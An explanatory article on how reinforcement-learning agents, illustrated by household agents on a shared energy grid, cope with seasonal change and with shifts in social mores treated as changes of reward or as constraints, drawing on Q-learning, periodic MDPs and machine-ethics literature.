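# How learned agents adapt to seasonal change and to shifts in social ethical norms

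## How agents learn behaviour from rewards

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to behave. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and over many repetitions it shifts towards the actions that bring the most reward. Its behaviour comes to fit the conditions it was trained in, but those conditions can change. Winter, for example, raises the demand for heating. A society may also come to disapprove of conduct it used to tolerate, so that its mores, the ethical norms commonly accepted at a given time, differ from those that shaped the agent's rewards. The question of how a learned agent can keep up with both kinds of change belongs to both reinforcement learning and machine ethics, the study of how autonomous systems can behave ethically.

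### A household agent and its world

An agent might decide each hour how much electricity a household draws from a shared neighbourhood grid. The state is everything about the agent's world at that hour, including the temperature outside, the charge in the home battery, the energy left on the grid and the needs of every neighbour. The agent rarely has access to all of this. It receives only an observation, perhaps the battery charge, the hour and the current supply. Its action is the amount it draws, say 1, 2 or 3 kilowatt-hours.

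The reward function is the rule that scores each action. A designer might add points for a warm home and subtract points for drawing a lot of energy while a neighbour goes short. Ethical considerations can enter the agent's learning in this way. *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning of Multi-Agent Ethically-Aligned Behaviours* (Chaput, Boissier and Guillermin, 2023) explains that the reward indicates only how satisfactory an action was, so the agent has to try different actions to find the best one.

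Training produces a policy, the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each situation, or state. A deterministic policy assigns one action to each state, while a stochastic policy assigns a probability to each possible action, such as a 90% chance of drawing 2 kilowatt-hours on a cold evening and a 10% chance of drawing 3.

The agent tries to maximise its total reward over time, which can mean accepting less reward in the present hour. For example, emptying the battery at five o'clock warms the house at five but leaves it cold at nine. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The next reward counts in full, the one after it is multiplied by γ, the one after that by γ², and so on, so with γ = 0 only the next reward matters. With γ = 0.9, a reward delayed by ten hours counts for about 35% as much, and an endless stream of one point per hour adds up to 10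 instead of infinity.

The standard mathematical framework for learning from rewards is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state after a given action in a given state, a reward function, and usually a discount factor. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. If the state includes the battery charge, for example, the probabilities don't also depend on how the battery reached that charge.

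In its usual form, the framework also assumes stationarity, meaning that the transition function and the reward function never change. The state can still change, as when night falls, the battery runs down or grid conditions worsen for a few hours. But the same action in the same state always has the same outcome probabilities and earns the same reward, so old experience never goes out of date and the best policy remains the best. Non-stationarity is change over time in the environment's dynamics or in the reward function, and it removes both guarantees.

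### One Q-learning update

Q-learning, which Watkins and Dayan analysed in 1992, is among the best-known ways to learn a policy. In its basic form the agent keeps a table with a row for each state and a column for each action. The entry Q(s, a) estimates the long-run discounted reward of taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step the agent corrects one entry:

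Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) × Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the state that followed, and the maximum is taken over all actions a′ available in s′. The bracketed term is the target, a new estimate that combines r with the table's current estimate of later rewards. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the old entry moves towards the target.

Suppose the entry for drawing 2 kilowatt-hours on a cold evening is 5.0. The agent draws that amount, receives a reward of 2, and moves to a night state with a half-full battery, where the highest entry is 6.0. With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, the target is 2 + 0.9 × 6.0 = 7.4, and the new entry is 0.9 × 5.0 + 0.1 × 7.4 = 5.24. If the target stayed at 7.4, seven such visits would close slightly more than half of the gap between 5.0 and 7.4. The agent can then use the table as its policy by taking the action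 with the highest entry in each state.

Tables quickly become too large to manage. Chaput and colleagues describe a household that can request from 0 to 1,000 watt-hours in steps of one, which gives 1,001 possible actions. Adding a second decision, how much energy to buy, produces more than a million combinations. *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, a review by Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024), describes one common remedy, which is to replace the table with a neural network that estimates the entries.

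### Exploration, and why training winds down

An agent that always takes the action with the highest entry can get stuck. If its first attempt at drawing 1 kilowatt-hour falls in a bad hour, the entry for that action drops and the agent may never try it again. Chaput's (2022) doctoral thesis from Lyon, *Learning behaviours aligned with moral values in a multi-agent system*, illustrates this problem with a row of gambling machines whose payouts the player does not know. Each pull improves the estimate for one machine only, so the player must choose each time whether to exploit the machine that looks best so far or explore the others.

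The simplest compromise is the ε-greedy rule. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines it as taking the action that looks best with probability 1 − ε and a random action with probability ε. With ε = 0.1 and three possible draws, the household agent takes the one that looks best about 93% of the time and each of the others about 3%. On a textbook test of 2,000 randomly generated problems with ten options each, a learner that never explored found the best option in only about a third of the problems. A learner with ε = 0.1 usually found it, but never chose it more than 91% of the time, because it kept making random choices after it had nothing left to discover.

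Agents are therefore usually made to explore less as training proceeds. *Exploration in Knowledge Transfer Utilizing Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes an agent that takes mostly random actions at the start, then explores less often as it gathers knowledge.

Learning rates often shrink for a similar reason. Rewards are noisy, and with a constant α the entries keep fluctuating with the latest few rewards. Standard convergence proofs therefore require learning rates that fall towards zero, but slowly enough that the agent can still correct a bad starting estimate. The simplest schedule, for an agent that only averages an action's rewards, is α = 1/n on the nth try. The estimate is then the average of all the rewards so far, and the thousandth reward has a weight of one thousandth.

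Both habits work well in a stationary world but hinder the agent after a change. With α at 0.001, the update worked out above would move the entry from 5.0 to only 5.0024, and closing half the gap would take about 700 visits instead of seven. Low exploration makes this worse, because an agent that almost never tries a different draw is unlikely to discover that another draw has become the best. This holds even when rewards have no noise. Constant learning rates avoid the slowdown, but their estimates never quite settle.

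Many developers go further and switch learning off when they put the agent to use. The policy is then frozen, meaning that the numbers in its table or network no longer change. A frozen policy can still produce different actions in different states, so the household agent may draw more energy on a cold evening than on a mild one, but a new reward function has no effect on it. Chaput discusses a common arrangement for training several agents, in which developers pool all the agents' data during training and keep each agent's data separate once the agents are in use. Developers who use this arrangement assume that learning ends in the laboratory, which rules out continual learning, where an agent keeps learning for as long as it is in use.

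### Several learners on one grid

If every household in a neighbourhood has a learning agent, the world becomes non-stationary for each agent even when the seasons and social norms stay fixed. When most agents draw heavily, the grid is usually short of energy, but once they learn restraint it has energy to spare, and a heavier draw may score well again. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) calls this the moving target problem, and *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) warns that each agent can enter an endless cycle of adapting to the others. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) adds that an agent's expected return can change even when its own policy and the underlying environment have not, and that the convergence guarantees of single-agent algorithms then no longer apply.

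Agents can still do well without a guarantee. Chaput cites work from 2012 in which agents that ignored one another's learning did well in some environments. The alternative is to give each agent information about the others. Of the 24 suitable algorithms that Chaput took from an earlier survey, only two, including Q-learning, need only an agent's own observations and rewards. The other 22 require at least the other agents' actions, and seven of them also require the other agents' rewards. On an energy grid, that would mean access to neighbouring households' consumption habits, which may be unacceptable or even illegal.

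It is also hard to score agents fairly when they share an environment. If every agent receives the group's score, a wasteful household in a careful neighbourhood scores as well as its neighbours and has little reason to change. If each agent receives only its own score, it benefits from being greedy. Chaput and colleagues give the example of two agents that meet at a narrow bridge. Neither gives way, because waiting would lower its own reward, so neither crosses.

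The difference reward is a way between these two. It is the group's score with the agent minus the group's score without it:

Dᵢ = G(z) − G(z₋ᵢ)

G(z) is the group's score for the actual situation and everyone's actions, and G(z₋ᵢ) is the score the group would have had if agent i had not acted. Suppose a neighbourhood scores 80 on some measure of fair supply. If it would have scored 74 without one household's action, that household's agent receives +6. If it would have scored 85, the agent receives −5. Some versions replace the agent's action with a fixed default action instead of removing it, and *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (2020) notes that the choice of default can be problematic. The same paper states that any action that raises an agent's difference reward also raises the group's score, which makes the method attractive. This holds because the subtracted term does not depend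 on what the agent did.

Calculating a difference reward requires knowing what the group would have scored without the agent. Where designers have a formula for the group's score, they can recompute it without the agent. Otherwise they need a simulator that can return to any moment, and an extra simulation for each agent. Moghaddasi (2026) built such a simulator in *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* and used it to train eight firefighting agents to contain a spreading fire, with the same algorithm but different rewards. The burn score, where lower is better, was 26.6% when all agents shared one reward and 20.9% with difference rewards. Difference rewards also beat a purely local reward in all eight paired runs. A substitute that needs less computation, in which a neural network learned to estimate each agent's contribution, did no better than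 the shared reward. So the gain seems to depend on measuring each agent's contribution accurately, not just on giving agents individual feedback.

### Where the question comes from

Early work in machine ethics largely neglected changing norms. Much of it gave agents fixed rules, often taken from moral philosophy. A person can rewrite such rules by hand, but the agent cannot revise them itself when the social consensus changes. Other systems learned from data. GenEth, a system from 2018, derived a logical formula from ethicists' decisions on sample cases, and another 2018 project rewarded an agent for behaving like the average human in a dataset. Chaput and colleagues point out that if society's norms changed, either system would probably need a new dataset and have to be retrained from scratch.

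*Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (Nallur, 2020), a survey of the field, compared ten approaches and found that only one had continuous learning. That approach was a 2015 proposal by Stuart Armstrong for agents that update their own values, which Nallur lists as tested neither in simulation nor with users. The only approach that used reinforcement learning did not learn continuously. Nallur included continuous learning in the comparison because "all social mores are subject to change" and any long-lived system must adapt to the people around it. Nallur did not consider this urgent, since most systems had not yet been in use for long enough, but expected it to matter when one system serves different communities.

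Ten hand-picked approaches are a small sample, and the count is old. Vishwanath and colleagues reviewed work published before January 2024 and found that reinforcement learning had spread through machine ethics only since the earlier surveys. In the papers they classified, researchers seeking ethical behaviour most often altered the reward function. If the reward function encodes the ethics, a shift in ethical norms reaches the agent as a change of reward.

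Chaput's 2022 thesis treats seasonal change and changes in accepted mores as one problem of adaptation for agents that share a simulated energy grid. A season can alter the transition function and a shift in mores alters the reward function, but in Q-learning both affect the same target, r + γ × max Q(s′, a′). An agent that is still exploring and updating its Q-table moves towards the new target in either case, without a separate mechanism for ethics.

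## Seasonal change and other changes in the environment

A non-stationary decision process is a Markov decision process whose transition and reward functions can change over time. These functions are written P_t(s′ | s, a) and r_t(s, a), and they may differ between step 100 and step 5,000. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Dynamically Varying Environments*, Padakandla (2020) calls each pair of transition and reward functions a context, and each step at which the context changes a changepoint. A process with no changepoints is stationary, while in the most extreme case the context changes at every step.

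If the changes followed no pattern at all, past experience would tell the agent nothing about the next step, and it could not learn. Researchers therefore assume some structure:

- **Sudden change** replaces one context with another at a single step. Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Efficient Experience Replay in Non-stationary Environments*, altered the friction and joint damping of simulated robots halfway through training.
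- **Gradual change** moves the functions a little at a time. Jali, Pathak and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Policy Gradient for Average Reward Non-Stationary RL*, mention recommendation systems whose users' preferences evolve.
- **Periodic change** repeats on a fixed cycle. *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a review, gives the example of a taxi-driving agent that meets different traffic and demand in the morning rush hour, at lunchtime and in the evening.
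- **Random switching** moves the process between a few contexts by chance. The quality of a radio channel, for instance, may jump between good and poor.

These patterns can overlap. If summer turns into winter overnight on the same date each year, the change is sudden on that day and periodic over the years. Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, suggest describing any such setting by what changes, how it changes over time and how much of the change the agent can observe. For seasons, how much the agent can observe matters most.

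### Seeing the date

If a household agent observes the date, the season is part of the state. A mild evening on 10 July and a mild evening on 10 January are then different states, each with its own outcome probabilities that stay the same every year, and a fixed policy can draw more energy in July than in January. If the agent does not observe the date, the two evenings look identical to it but the best action differs, so the environment itself seems to change. The season is then a hidden context, a condition that affects which action is best but that the agent does not observe.

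*Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* states this as a general equivalence. Any process with changing transitions or rewards can be rewritten as a stationary one whose state includes the time, and if the agent can't observe the time, the process is partially observable. This rewriting doesn't always help the agent learn. If the agent adds a running count of steps to its state, it never meets the same state twice, so it can't reuse anything it learns. A date such as 10 July recurs every year, so the agent can reuse what it learned on that date in earlier years.

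A small example with 180-day seasons shows how much this information helps. In summer, a large energy draw scores 1.0 and a small one 0.6. In winter, when energy is scarce, the large draw scores 0.0 and the small one 0.8. The designer may use the same scoring rule all year, so that only the consequences of each draw change.

An agent that always makes the large draw averages 0.5, and one that always makes the small draw averages 0.7. Choosing between them at random gives an average between these two, so 0.7 is the best a fixed policy can do if it ignores the season. A season-aware policy earns 1.0 in summer and 0.8 in winter, an average of 0.9.

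A learner that does not see the date can recover part of the difference. Suppose it keeps its old action for 20 days after each switch and then changes to the right one. At the start of winter it loses 0.8 a day, 16 points in total. At the start of summer it loses 0.4 a day, 8 points in total. Those 24 points, spread over 360 days, lower its average from 0.9 to about 0.83. In general, a lag of L days gives an average of 0.9 − L/300. With a 60-day lag the learner averages 0.7, the same as the fixed policy of always making the small draw, and with a longer lag it does worse. The average loss depends on the lag as a share of the season, so if seasons lasted only 60 days, a 20-day lag would cancel the benefit of learning.

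An agent can also use memory to cope with a hidden season. In this example every reward reveals the season, since only summer gives rewards of 1.0 or 0.6. A fixed policy based on yesterday's reward would therefore be wrong for only one day after each switch and would average about 0.897. Real rewards are noisier, so an agent may need to combine many of them to infer the season.

Tang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Forager*, studied seasonal change in a simulated world where an agent collects mushrooms. The rewards for each colour of mushroom changed every 250,000 steps on a hidden schedule. At first the agent could profit only from purple mushrooms in the top region, and after the switch only from orange ones in the bottom region. Two standard agents without memory had to keep relearning. When the researchers froze them after 5 million steps, so that they stopped learning, each could collect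 mushrooms effectively only in the region that was profitable at that moment. Adding a running average of recent rewards to the agents' inputs improved the performance of both, whether they kept learning or were frozen. Every agent the researchers froze, including those with more elaborate memories, still did worse than when it kept learning, so memory replaced only part of the relearning.

A controller may also lack information other than the date. Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *ADAPT*, point out that a building's sensors do not measure the heat stored in its walls and floors, and that the effect of heating or cooling may appear only several control steps later. Even a controller that knew the exact date would therefore still have a hidden context. To address this, they predicted indoor temperatures from recent history and gave the predictions to the controller. In simulation, this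 cut energy use by 7.3% and discomfort by 30.2% compared with the strongest alternative, and performance fell only slightly when they moved the system between summer and winter.

### Periodic decision processes

In a periodic decision process, the transition probabilities and rewards repeat every N steps, so P_{t+N} = P_t and r_{t+N} = r_t. Adding the phase n to the state makes the process stationary. The new state is the pair (s, n), where n increases by one at each step and returns to 1 after N. In the household example, N is 360 and the phase is the day of the year.

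Aniket and Chattopadhyay (2022), in *Online Reinforcement Learning for Periodic MDP*, built a learning algorithm called PUCRL2 on this idea. It counts the outcomes of each action in each state and phase. It uses these counts to work out which transition and reward functions are still plausible, picks the most favourable ones, and follows the policy that would be best if they were correct. This optimism leads the agent to try actions it has rarely tried before. The algorithm repeats the calculation whenever the count for any combination of state, phase and action doubles.

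They proved a limit on the algorithm's regret, the total reward it loses compared with the best long-run average that a phase-aware policy can achieve. With S states, A actions and rewards between 0 and 1, the regret after T steps is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

34 × D × S × N × √(A × T × log(T/δ))

Here D is the diameter, roughly the longest average time the agent needs to get from one combination of state and phase to another using the quickest policy. Because the bound grows more slowly than T, the average loss per step shrinks towards zero, so the agent eventually does as well per step as if it had known the cycle's rewards and transitions from the start.

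In the household example, with one state, two actions, 360 phases and δ = 0.05, the bound exceeds the largest possible loss for about the first four trillion years. The bound covers the worst case, and the algorithm should learn far faster in practice. In a test with two states, two actions and 6,000 steps, it collected more reward than three competing algorithms, with periods of both 5 and 15. Aniket and Chattopadhyay (2023), in *Online Reinforcement Learning in Periodic MDP*, improved the guarantee with a second algorithm, PUCRLB, whose regret bound grows with the square root of N rather than with N. They also proposed versions for an unknown period, provided the agent has a list of candidate periods.

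Knowing that the change is periodic matters for these proofs. Many guarantees for other kinds of change depend on a variation budget, the total amount by which the rewards and transitions change during the run. In the household example, the reward for a large draw changes by 1.0 at every switch, so the budget grows by 2 each year. Dynamic regret is the reward lost compared with a policy that is best at every moment. Jali and colleagues' bound on it grows as the budget to the power 1/6 times T to the power 5/6. If the budget grows in proportion to T, so does the bound, and it no longer shows that the average loss shrinks. Aniket and Chattopadhyay make the same point about two earlier algorithms.

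Designers also have to choose how finely to divide the year. With 360 daily phases, an agent that starts from nothing needs at least two years to try both draws on every date. With only two phases, summer and winter, it could try both within two days of each season's start. But knowing only the season may not be enough. A household that can store fuel should fill its store shortly before winter, so it has to know how much of the summer is left. Loussouarn, Nayak and Leung (2026), in *Single or Multiple Policies for Phase-Structured Reinforcement Learning?*, show that for a periodic schedule the phase and a clock that restarts with each phase are sufficient. A clock that never restarts would also be sufficient, but the agent could not reuse data from earlier cycles.

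Their main question was whether an agent should learn one policy for the whole cycle or a separate one for each phase. In principle it makes no difference, because one policy that observes the phase can reproduce any set of separate policies. In practice, separate policies avoid conflicts between the seasons, but with two equal seasons each gets only half the training data. A policy trained only on summer may also leave the household badly prepared for winter. Loussouarn and colleagues express the trade-off as a condition. A separate policy is better for a phase when

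(1 − λ) × G > λ × K

where λ is the share of the phase in which conditions inherited from the previous one still matter, K is what the separate policy loses per step during that time, and G is what it gains per step afterwards. With G = 0.05 and K = 0.10, the separate policy is better if the inherited conditions matter for a fifth of the season, but worse if they matter for half of it. In their experiments, changing the length of the phases or the amount of training could reverse which approach did better.

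### Random switching

Some conditions recur without a fixed schedule. *Reinforcement Learning in Switching Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes* (Amiri and Magnússon, 2025) studies processes in which a hidden Markov chain selects the context at each step. The agent observes the state but not the context. The motivating example is a radio transmitter that chooses a frequency band without knowing whether the channel is excellent, good, fair or poor.

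They set out to prove that Q-learning still converges in such a world if learning rates shrink and the agent explores enough. It converges to the best policy for an averaged environment, in which each context is weighted by how often it occurs. Suppose that the household's season has a 1-in-180 chance of switching each day. Seasons then last 180 days on average, and each takes up half the time. The averaged rewards are 0.5 for the large draw and 0.7 for the small one, so once the agent converges, it takes the small draw whatever the season and earns 0.7. A learner with a constant learning rate could do better if it adjusted to each new season quickly enough.

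The average is exact in this example because there is only one state. With more states, some can be more common in certain seasons, as when the battery is usually empty in winter. The agent's experience with an empty battery would then come mostly from winter, but Amiri and Magnússon's formula gives winter the same weight in every state. Their result therefore seems to be stated too generally. It also excludes seasons that follow a fixed cycle, because the proofs require a chain that does not.

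Amiri and Magnússon also argue that the agent can't work out which context it is in. They prove that no method of guessing beats chance in the worst case. But in that worst case, every context has the same transition function, and the agent must guess from a history of states and actions that leaves out rewards. In the household example, a single reward is enough to identify the season.

### A drifting climate, a warm winter and other learners

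Climate change breaks the assumption that each year repeats the last. Suppose that each year summer gets one day longer and winter one day shorter. After 20 years, a frozen policy that still follows the old calendar makes the small draw on 20 days that are now in summer, and loses 8 points a year. That is far less than the initial gap of 72 points a year between the season-aware and season-blind policies, so an outdated calendar can be useful for a long time. But the loss keeps growing unless the agent keeps learning.

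A drifting climate is best treated as both periodic and gradual change. *Flow-Corrected Thompson Sampling for Non-Stationary Contextual Bandits* (2026) describes a weighting in which an old observation counts for more if it comes from a similar point in the cycle, and for slightly less with each full cycle that has passed. If the weight falls by 10% a year and similarity fades over about ten days, an observation from the same date last year has a weight of 0.9, one from the same date ten years ago 0.35, and one from thirty days ago about 0.01. An agent that simply preferred recent data would instead learn about early winter from late autumn.

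If unusually warm winters have always occurred once in twenty years, another one does not make the process non-stationary. Only a change in how often they occur would do that, and a single winter can't show such a change. But if the agent observes only the date, the warmth is a hidden context, and the agent will save energy that it could have used. An agent that also observes the temperature can respond, provided its training included similar weather.

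*Physics-informed Modularized Neural Network for Advanced Building Control by Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a failure of this last kind in a real building. The researchers had trained a controller on about a month of data from January and February. On 11 March, when it was much warmer outside than on any day in the training data, the controller switched the cooling off. This could happen even if the building's physics had not changed. The researchers then retrained the controller on all the historical data.

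Other learning agents also change the environment, but their changes don't follow the calendar. *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes passive change, which happens regardless of what the agent does, from active change, which depends on its actions. For a single household, seasonal change is passive, because what it draws from the grid doesn't affect when winter comes. Neighbours who learn cause active change, because they respond to a grid that the household has helped to deplete. The unobserved part of the environment then includes the neighbours' current policies and their rules for updating them.

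On a shared grid, the two kinds of change interact. When winter begins, neighbours who can't see the date may go on drawing heavily for 20 days, so even an agent that knows the date faces a shortage that eases as they adapt. The date would be enough to predict this shortage if it followed the same course every year, but not if the neighbours adapted faster each winter or reacted to the agent's own draws.

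## Shifts in social mores modelled as changes of reward

A shift in mores can change how people judge an action even if its consequences stay the same. Chaput and colleagues treat such a shift as a change of reward. This modelling step depends on three premises:

1. A designer can state a society's mores as values, such as comfort or fairness.
2. A designer can score how well each action serves those values.
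3. An agent that maximises the total score will behave as the mores require.

If all three premises are true, a shift in mores changes the scores, so it is a change of reward. In *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) find a similar line of thought behind much recent work in machine ethics. They call it sensible but very general, and each premise faces objections.

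### From mores to a reward

Mores include rules as well as values. A rule such as "take no more than your share in a shortage" prescribes an action, while a value such as fairness is only a standard for judging actions. *Understanding Technology-Induced Value Change* (van de Poel and Kudina, 2022) argues that values may suggest actions but do not directly guide them. Two neighbours who both value fairness may therefore disagree about whether a heavy draw is acceptable. A designer can avoid this ambiguity by basing the reward on the rule, for example by subtracting a point whenever a household exceeds its share, but must then choose one interpretation of fairness.

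It can also be unclear which norms a society accepts. *Understanding value change* (van de Poel, 2022) discusses what Cristina Bicchieri calls pluralistic ignorance, in which people follow a norm they privately reject because they think everyone else supports it. In Sudan and Burkina Faso, for example, surveys find low support for female genital cutting even though the practice is widespread. A designer who inferred mores from behaviour alone would reward a norm that few people endorse. The designer can base the reward on either behaviour or private approval, but has to decide which.

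Rewards come in degrees but right and wrong do not, so Knoks and Slavkovik conclude that a reward can express how good an action is, but not whether it is right. They suggest calling an action right if it belongs to the policy that maximises total reward. They are more troubled that a single number hides the reasons behind it. Someone who breaks a dinner promise to save a drowning child does the right thing but may still owe the friend an apology, and a high total score would not show the broken promise. Designers can reduce this problem by scoring each value separately, sometimes with a separate judging agent for each, and combining the scores only at the end. They can then revise one value without changing the others.

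In a standard Markov decision process, the reward depends only on the present state and action. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that some tasks have no suitable reward function of this kind. One of their examples can be adapted to the energy grid. Suppose a household may draw heavily in the morning or in the evening, but not both, and all the permitted combinations are equally good. A heavy morning draw must then earn as much as a light one, and the same goes for the evening. Drawing heavily at both times therefore earns the same as any permitted combination, so the agent has no reason to avoid it.

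The designer could add the morning's draw to the state, so that the reward penalises only a second heavy draw. This is better than making all heavy draws score slightly less than light ones, which would put the forbidden combination last but also discourage the permitted heavy draws. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) notes that a simple change to the state also resolves one of Abel and colleagues' counterexamples. The premise therefore holds more often if the agent can observe everything that the mores depend on.

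### Six shifts on one grid

On an evening of shortage, the grid holds 6 kilowatt-hours (kWh) and a household can draw 1, 2 or 3 kWh. These draws score 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0 respectively for comfort (C), and 1.0, 0.8 and 0.3 for fairness to the neighbours (F). If comfort and fairness have equal weight, the best draw is 2 kWh. The table shows how six shifts in mores would affect this choice.

| Shift | Reward after the shift | 1 kWh | 2 kWh | 3 kWh | Best draw | Better written as |
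|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5C + 0.5F | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 2 kWh | Reward |
| Clean energy (S) becomes a value | 0.5C + 0.5F + 0.5S | 1.15 | 1.00 | 0.65 | 1 kWh | Reward |
| Fairness stops mattering | 0.5C | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 3 kWh | Reward |
| Fairness gains weight | 0.2C + 0.8F | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.44 | 1 kWh | Reward |
| A fair draw must leave 5 kWh on the grid, up from 4 | 0.5C, plus 0.5 if 5 kWh remain | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 1 kWh | Reward for single draws, constraint for a limit over a season |
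| Draws above 1 kWh become forbidden | 0.5C + 0.5F, permitted draws only | 0.65 | – | – | 1 kWh | Constraint |
| The next street comes to count | 0.5C + 0.5F, with F averaged over both streets | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1 kWh | Reward for an average, constraint for a guaranteed minimum |

Clean energy scores 1.0, 0.5 and 0.0 here, because larger draws rely on a gas generator. The next street's fairness scores are 1.0, 0.2 and 0.1. In the threshold example, fairness is all or nothing, and 2 kWh was the best draw under the old limit.

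Adding a value, dropping one and changing the weights are mathematically the same operation, since an absent value has a weight of zero. In practice, a new value also requires a new measurement. If the agent can't observe where its energy comes from, the source is a hidden context, and the agent can't tell an evening of clean energy from an evening of dirty energy. Similarly, if the agent is now expected to consider the next street's needs, someone has to measure them.

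Five of the six shifts make 1 kWh the best draw, so a designer who sees only that households draw less can't tell which shift has occurred. But the shifts lead to different behaviour on other evenings. On a windy night when all the energy is clean, the clean-energy term is the same for every draw, so the agent returns to 2 kWh. A ban on larger draws would still limit it to 1 kWh.

*Design for value change* (van de Poel, 2018) proposed a classification of value change in technology, and *Value Change in Energy Systems* (van de Poel and Taebi, 2022) summarises its five types. New values can emerge, different values can become relevant to a technology, and existing values can gain or lose importance. People can also reinterpret a value, and designers can specify or embody it differently. The moving threshold in the table is a change of specification. The classification has no separate type for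 prohibitions or a wider circle of people, though both could follow from a new interpretation of fairness.

Energy systems provide real examples. According to van de Poel and Taebi, sustainability has featured in discussions of energy policy only since the 1980s, and energy justice and energy democracy emerged as values about a decade before they wrote. On digital energy platforms, security has come to include cybersecurity. Such changes can be expensive because energy systems are hard to alter once built. TU Delft's *Value change in the energy transition* gives the early closure of German nuclear plants as an example. A designer can rewrite a reward function far more quickly, but the agent still has to relearn its behaviour and can use only the equipment already installed.

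### When a constraint fits better

Vishwanath and colleagues found that some researchers treat ethics as an additional reward and others as a constraint. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) explains that a constrained Markov decision process adds cost functions and bounds to the usual elements. For example, a cost function might count the neighbours who go short, and a bound would limit that number. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) describes the agent's problem as finding the policy that best accomplishes its mission among those that satisfy the norms. Under this approach, a shift in mores can change which policies are allowed without changing the reward.

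A prohibition modelled as a fixed penalty can fail when conditions change. Suppose a designer discourages draws above 1 kWh with a penalty of 0.2. That is enough on the evening in the table, where the rewards become 0.65, 0.55 and 0.45. But on a freezing night when comfort counts ten times as much, the rewards become 2.0, 3.7 and 4.95, and the agent draws 3 kWh. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) makes the general point that a large enough task reward can outweigh any finite penalty.

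This objection is weaker if the designer knows the largest possible reward. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, total discounted future reward cannot exceed 10, so a penalty above 10 always makes the forbidden act a bad choice. But an agent that explores will still break the rule. With ε-greedy exploration and ε = 0.1, it makes a forbidden draw on about 7% of evenings, however large the penalty. Removing forbidden draws from the agent's options prevents this. Vishwanath and colleagues note that some researchers require ethical behaviour during training too, which for an agent that never stops learning means at all times.

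Constraints also have drawbacks. *Alignment by Socialization* points out that later experience cannot undo a hard prohibition, even a mistaken one. When mores relax, someone has to lift the ban by hand. In one experiment from *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), a shield kept an agent out of certain states, but the agent never learned to avoid them. If a designer removed such a shield too early, the unwanted behaviour could return. A French research project, described by Matignon in *Adaptive Co-Construction of Ethics for LifElong TRrustworthy AI*, combines the two approaches, with lifelong learning of ethical behaviour within limits set by a separate process.

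Limits on long-run behaviour are even harder to express as rewards. Suppose neighbours may go short on at most 10% of evenings, and a 3 kWh draw leaves one of them short but gives 0.3 more points of comfort than a 2 kWh draw. The agent always draws 3 kWh if the penalty for a shortage is below 0.3, and never does if it is above 0.3. At exactly 0.3, every mix of the two draws scores the same, so the agent has no reason to stop at 10%. If mores tightened the limit to 5%, no change in the penalty could convey the new limit.

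Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, proved a general version of this result. A single reward can reproduce a ranking of policies based on several objectives only if the ranking corresponds to a weighted sum of those objectives. Apart from a few special cases, this rules out long-run thresholds, strict priorities and rankings by the worst-scoring objective, such as ranking policies by how much the worst-off household receives in total. They also showed that a designer can make any fixed policy that assigns a single action to each state optimal. But the designer would have to know the right policy already, and learning agents often stop short of the optimum, so the ranking of imperfect policies matters too. Adding information to the state can again help. If the agent observes how many shortages have occurred this season, the designer can penalise only those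 above the limit.

### Changes that resemble a shift in mores

A new fact can reverse a judgement while the underlying values stay the same. Van de Poel reports that before the contraceptive pill, Dutch general practitioners were reluctant to prescribe contraceptives because the available methods were unreliable and the doctors did not want to contribute to the number of abortions. The pill was very reliable, so the same concern became a reason to prescribe it.

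Neighbours on the grid might install batteries, so that a heavy evening draw no longer leaves them short of power. If the reward function penalises heavy draws directly, the designer must now rewrite it, even though mores have not changed. The designer can keep a reward function that penalises shortages, because the agent will learn that heavy draws now cause fewer of them. Designers can therefore avoid some such rewrites by scoring consequences instead of acts.

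People may also come to understand an unchanged value better. Van de Poel suggests treating value change as a change in justified beliefs about what is valuable, often prompted by experience with a technology. Such beliefs can change even if what is valuable does not. Van de Poel and Taebi describe a similar view by Anna Melnyk, who sees the energy transition as a reinterpretation of prosperity and sustainability, not a switch from one to the other. The agent receives a new reward either way, but there is more reason to store the old policy if mores might swing back than if the old reward was a mistake.

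Households can disagree about norms even when those norms aren't changing. Suppose half the households give fairness a weight of 0.8 and comfort 0.2, while the other half do the reverse. The first group prefers to draw 1 kWh and the second 3 kWh. Averaging their weights gives the original reward, whose best draw is 2 kWh, an amount neither group would choose. If older households are gradually replaced by younger ones that care more about fairness, the average changes even if no household changes its own weights.

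### Hibbard's proposal

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard 2015, first released in 2014) proposed that an advanced agent keep relearning human values as humanity changes. The agent would learn these values from a detailed model of the world and the people in it, because Hibbard considered it hopeless to write them down as rules. It would ask each modelled person to rate possible futures from 0 to 1, then combine the ratings into a utility function, which plays the role of a reward function. Hibbard admitted that there is no rigorous basis for adding different people's ratings, but thought that using only one person's values would make that person a dictator. The formula gives extra weight to improvements for people whose ratings are low.

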